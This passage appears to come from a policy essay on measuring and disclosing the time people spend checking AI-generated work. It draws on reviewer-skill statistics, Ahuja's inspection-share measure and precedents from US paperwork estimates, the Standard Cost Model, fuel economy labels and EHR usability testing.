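Firms that stop reviewing may still want people who can take over when an automatic check fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes questions for testing whether they could. The test should use the kind of cases people would face then, which may be unfamiliar because an automatic checker can fail when the work changes. The paper measures ability with d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often a reviewer flags faulty cases with how often they flag sound ones. Someone who flags 84% of faulty cases and 16% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2. With 100 cases of each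 kind, the standard error in the paper's illustration is about 0.25, so a reviewer with a measured d′ of 2 could have a true d′ anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. Even a test of 200 cases would therefore miss a moderate loss of skill.

### Ahuja's measure: how much needs checking

Ahuja reports the share of items a reviewer needs to inspect instead of the minutes spent. In the calculation, the reviewer starts with the items the model was least confident about and can stop when no more than 1% of all items should still be wrong. The experiment covered six kinds of document work from financial services and four AI models. Each model worked in three ways: with plain instructions, with instructions to cite a source and state its confidence for every item, and with an added pass in which it checked its own output.

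The plain version included no confidence levels, so the reviewer had to inspect everything. With citations and confidence levels, the reviewer had to inspect 49%. The second pass lowered this to 44%, but the system took 2.3 times as long as the plain version. The remaining errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 cases with citations and confidence levels and in 16 of 20 with the second pass, so neither version reliably met the target.

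Ahuja chose the stopping point using half of the documents and tested it on the other half, as a customer would have to. If Ahuja had chosen it knowing all the errors, the plain version's burden would have been 37.5% instead of 100%. A vendor should therefore disclose whether it set the stopping point before or after seeing the errors.

A buyer can turn the share of items inspected into minutes. If a document has 40 items and staff need 30 seconds to check each, inspecting 49% of them takes about ten minutes. The share may apply across customers better than minutes do because it doesn't depend on how fast people read, though it still depends on the documents. When the models summarised real filings, their stated confidence barely distinguished right statements from wrong ones, so a user would have little reason to skip anything.

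Ahuja's study had no participants, and its calculation assumes that a reviewer corrects every wrong item they inspect. In the experiments on source links, participants often accepted wrong answers even after opening a source. The share therefore describes the product, and only a trial with people can show how many errors reviewers would leave in.

### Precedents for reporting hidden time and use

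#### Hours printed on government forms

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, US federal agencies estimate how many hours the public needs to fill in each form, and the White House budget office must approve the form. This burden resembles that of checking AI output because the agency designs the form and other people spend the time.

Agencies rarely measure the public's paperwork burden. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) found that they generally relied on existing data, such as historical figures. Of the four agencies it reviewed, only the IRS reported collecting original data on the burden. Agencies must invite public comment, which could correct a bad estimate, but they often didn't ask about the hours. According to Nextgov's *The Government's Paperwork Problem is Undermining Public Trust* (2018), only 6 of 200 requests mentioned the estimates. Niskanen Center's *How to fix the Paperwork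 Reduction Act* adds that the comment process is rarely effective and causes enormous delays. Nobody can say how accurate most of these estimates are, because few people compare them with observed times.

#### The Standard Cost Model

The Dutch government developed the Standard Cost Model in the early 2000s to add up what regulations cost businesses in paperwork, and many other countries adopted it. It multiplies the time a task takes by the hourly wage, the number of businesses that do it and the number of times each does it a year. If a report takes three hours at €40 an hour, and 10,000 firms file it four times a year, the cost is €4.8 million a year.

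Officials usually get the three hours by interviewing a few typical firms and estimating how long a "normally efficient" one would need. This method is cheap, but its results are rough and not statistically representative. Businesses often noticed little change even when the official totals fell. Later versions also separated the costs a regulation adds from those a firm would have anyway. An AI disclosure needs the same distinction, because supervisors would check some of the work whoever had drafted it. In a trial, the group working by hand shows how much checking that is.

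#### Fuel economy

Carmakers measure fuel use by running cars on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The test is repeatable, so buyers can compare cars, but it doesn't reflect differences in how people drive. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency lowered the figures on its labels in the 1980s because drivers were getting fewer miles per gallon than the labels stated. It later added tests with faster driving, air conditioning and cold weather.

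Car manufacturers do most fuel economy testing themselves, and the EPA repeats roughly 15% to 20% of it. After an EPA investigation, Hyundai and Kia lowered the fuel economy figures for about 900,000 cars in 2012, and they later agreed to a $100 million penalty.

In Europe, carmakers learned to do well on an older test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars' real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017. A new test narrowed the gap. The European Commission later compared official figures with readings from the fuel meters in cars registered in 2021, and found that petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than the test had indicated. Plug-in hybrids used about three and a half times their official figure, mainly because people charged them less often than the test assumed. An AI vendor's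 figure could go wrong in the same way if the trial assumed users would open every source.

#### Usability tests of health records

American health software is the closest parallel, because its vendors already report how long tasks take. To get federal certification for functions such as ordering medication, a company must test them on users. ONC's *Safety enhanced design* (2025) requires the company to report the results for each task on a standard template, including the time taken and a satisfaction rating. The reports are published with the rest of the certification results, according to ONC's *Safety-enhanced design*, which also lists decision support tools among the nine functions covered.

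The *315(g)(3) SED Usability Test Report* (2025) from Omnivers, a small vendor, gives results for ten users who recorded, changed and looked up medication orders. All ten finished without errors, taking 118 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30. With so few users, the true average could plausibly be from 97 to 139 seconds. The report is brief and readable, but it has no comparison group, so a hospital can't tell whether 118 seconds is fast.

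Vendors often run the tests they report. Fenyves (2024) is listed as both the author of *EHR Usability Report for SolidPractice V2.0* and one of the two people who ran the tests. Certification doesn't guarantee a proper test. In Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards*, the researcher Raj Ratwani describes certified products whose vendors had not followed the testing standards.

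Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* explains that ONC's deregulation proposal listed these usability tests for removal, along with many other requirements. The final rule removes 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). A buyer who relies on the usability reports should confirm that the requirement is not among the 14.

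### Would a required figure be worth the trouble?

A checking-time figure can help a buyer choose between products even if it is wrong for each user. No driver gets exactly the advertised mileage, but a car that uses half as much fuel in the test will nearly always use less on the road. Still, as Celik and Al-Hashimi argue, one number can't describe the burden for everyone, because checking time depends on the material, the checker's expertise and the stakes. That is a good reason not to print "24 minutes" on a product without further explanation. Comparisons between products fail when the products rank differently for different groups, as they might if long explanations helped trainees but slowed experts. A vendor that sells to both groups should therefore test both.

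The stakes also affect how long people check. A trial can hold the stakes constant by telling every participant the same thing about the consequences, for example that a client will act on the brief. Buyers with higher stakes would then know to expect longer checking times.

AI products change much faster than cars, and a figure from June may describe a model that the vendor replaced in August. Repeating the whole trial every month isn't practical. Lijo calculates that a trial like METR's, with 246 tasks, can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks. A vendor could instead run a cheap automatic test on a fixed set of documents after each update, and repeat the human trial once a year or when the automatic results change noticeably. ONC's certification bodies already collect a record of interface changes every quarter.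 Each disclosure would also need a version number and an expiry date, because old tests otherwise stay in circulation. OmniMD (2018), a usability report, was still on a testing company's website in 2026.

The vendor also cannot assume that a more accurate version needs less checking, since people miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon, who found that keeping supervisors vigilant takes higher pay as AI gets more accurate. An automatic accuracy test would not detect either effect, so the yearly trial is still necessary.

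Vendors would also have good reason to game the figure. They could pick easy documents, recruit their fastest customers or coach people to check less. Drawing the tasks at random from customers' real work prevents vendors from picking easy ones, and describing the users exposes selective recruitment. The blind audit exposes coaching, as the skimming analysts in the specimen show. An older trick is to publish only a successful demonstration. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and working method in Ahuja's study, 57 got everything right in at least one run on one case, but only 32 also met Ahuja's standards for accuracy over all runs, consistency, real citations and useful confidence.

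The cost is a serious problem for small firms. Patwardhan and colleagues call GDPval expensive to build and run. For each AI model, their graders made nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. At more than an hour per comparison, that comes to about 2,000 hours of expert time per model, or less where graders ranked several models in one session.

The SampleDraft trial would be cheaper, because the firms needed the 800 briefs anyway. But auditors would need 400 hours to examine 1,200 documents at 20 minutes each. Writing half of the briefs by hand would add another 320 hours, because SampleDraft saves 48 minutes on each. At $60 an hour, the trial would cost about $43,000, not including the labeling of recordings.

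A vendor with ten employees may not be able to afford that. A rule could exempt small vendors if they state that they haven't measured checking time, so that buyers at least don't assume it is zero. Several small vendors could also share one task set and one group of auditors. Any vendor could publish the results of Ahuja's cheapest tests, which are to run the same input three times and to look for each cited passage in its source. Ahuja says these tests cost almost nothing.

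Workers object that screen recordings showing how long they read before approving a draft could easily end up in a performance review. A trial can limit this risk by using volunteers and keeping the recordings away from their employer. OmniMD's testers, for example, recorded participants' screens, faces and voices, then removed anything that linked the data to a person. Removing identifying details works less well in a trial of five people in one department, where colleagues can guess who was slowest. People may also check more carefully when recorded, which would make the published checking time too high and the defect rate too low. Both groups in a trial would be recorded, but the effect might be larger on the people with an AI draft, because they have more checking they could skip.

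### Who should do the measuring

Vendors can run a trial most easily, since they have the product, the customers and the money, but they also gain the most from a flattering result. Buyers have little reason to fool themselves, and they know their own documents, staff and consequences better than anyone else. However, each buyer would have to repeat the work, and a small organisation couldn't find enough tasks for a precise answer. Buyers may also choose not to publish their results, or have signed a contract that forbids it.

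An independent tester could use the same tasks and users for several products, which is the only good way to compare them. Someone has to pay the tester, though, and a tester that depends on vendors' fees has some reason to judge their products leniently. The tester would also need access to confidential documents or have to rely on public ones, such as company filings, which may be tidier than the documents people use at work.

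Regulators can force vendors to take part and punish false figures, but few have the staff to run trials on hundreds of products. They would also have to decide what counts as a defect in fields they don't know.

The work could be divided as it is in fuel economy testing. Vendors would test their own products by a fixed method, and an outside body would repeat a random sample of the tests, with penalties for results that don't hold up. The repeat tests matter more than the reporting form. Both the EPA and ONC received figures from the companies they regulate, but the EPA also repeated some of the tests. ONC's programme certified products whose vendors hadn't followed its testing standards, and the hour estimates on federal forms have had even less scrutiny.

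Data from use after the sale could also help, like the readings from cars' fuel meters. Similarly, for health records, Pew Charitable Trusts (2020) worked with the hospital group MedStar Health to identify 15 examples of data that the government could collect on safety problems related to usability. For AI, buyers could report how often staff changed or rejected a draft and how many defects were found later, without recording anyone's screen. They would still need to run their own small timed pilot, because the vendor's figure would be based on other people's staff.

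A general duty to publish all this seems premature, since nobody has yet tried the format on a real product. A narrower rule could start sooner, requiring any vendor that advertises hours saved to state how it measured them, whether the figure accounts for time spent checking and repairing the output, and how many defects remained in the finished work. Government agencies could ask for the same information when they buy, and the results would show whether vendors who follow the same method get comparable numbers.
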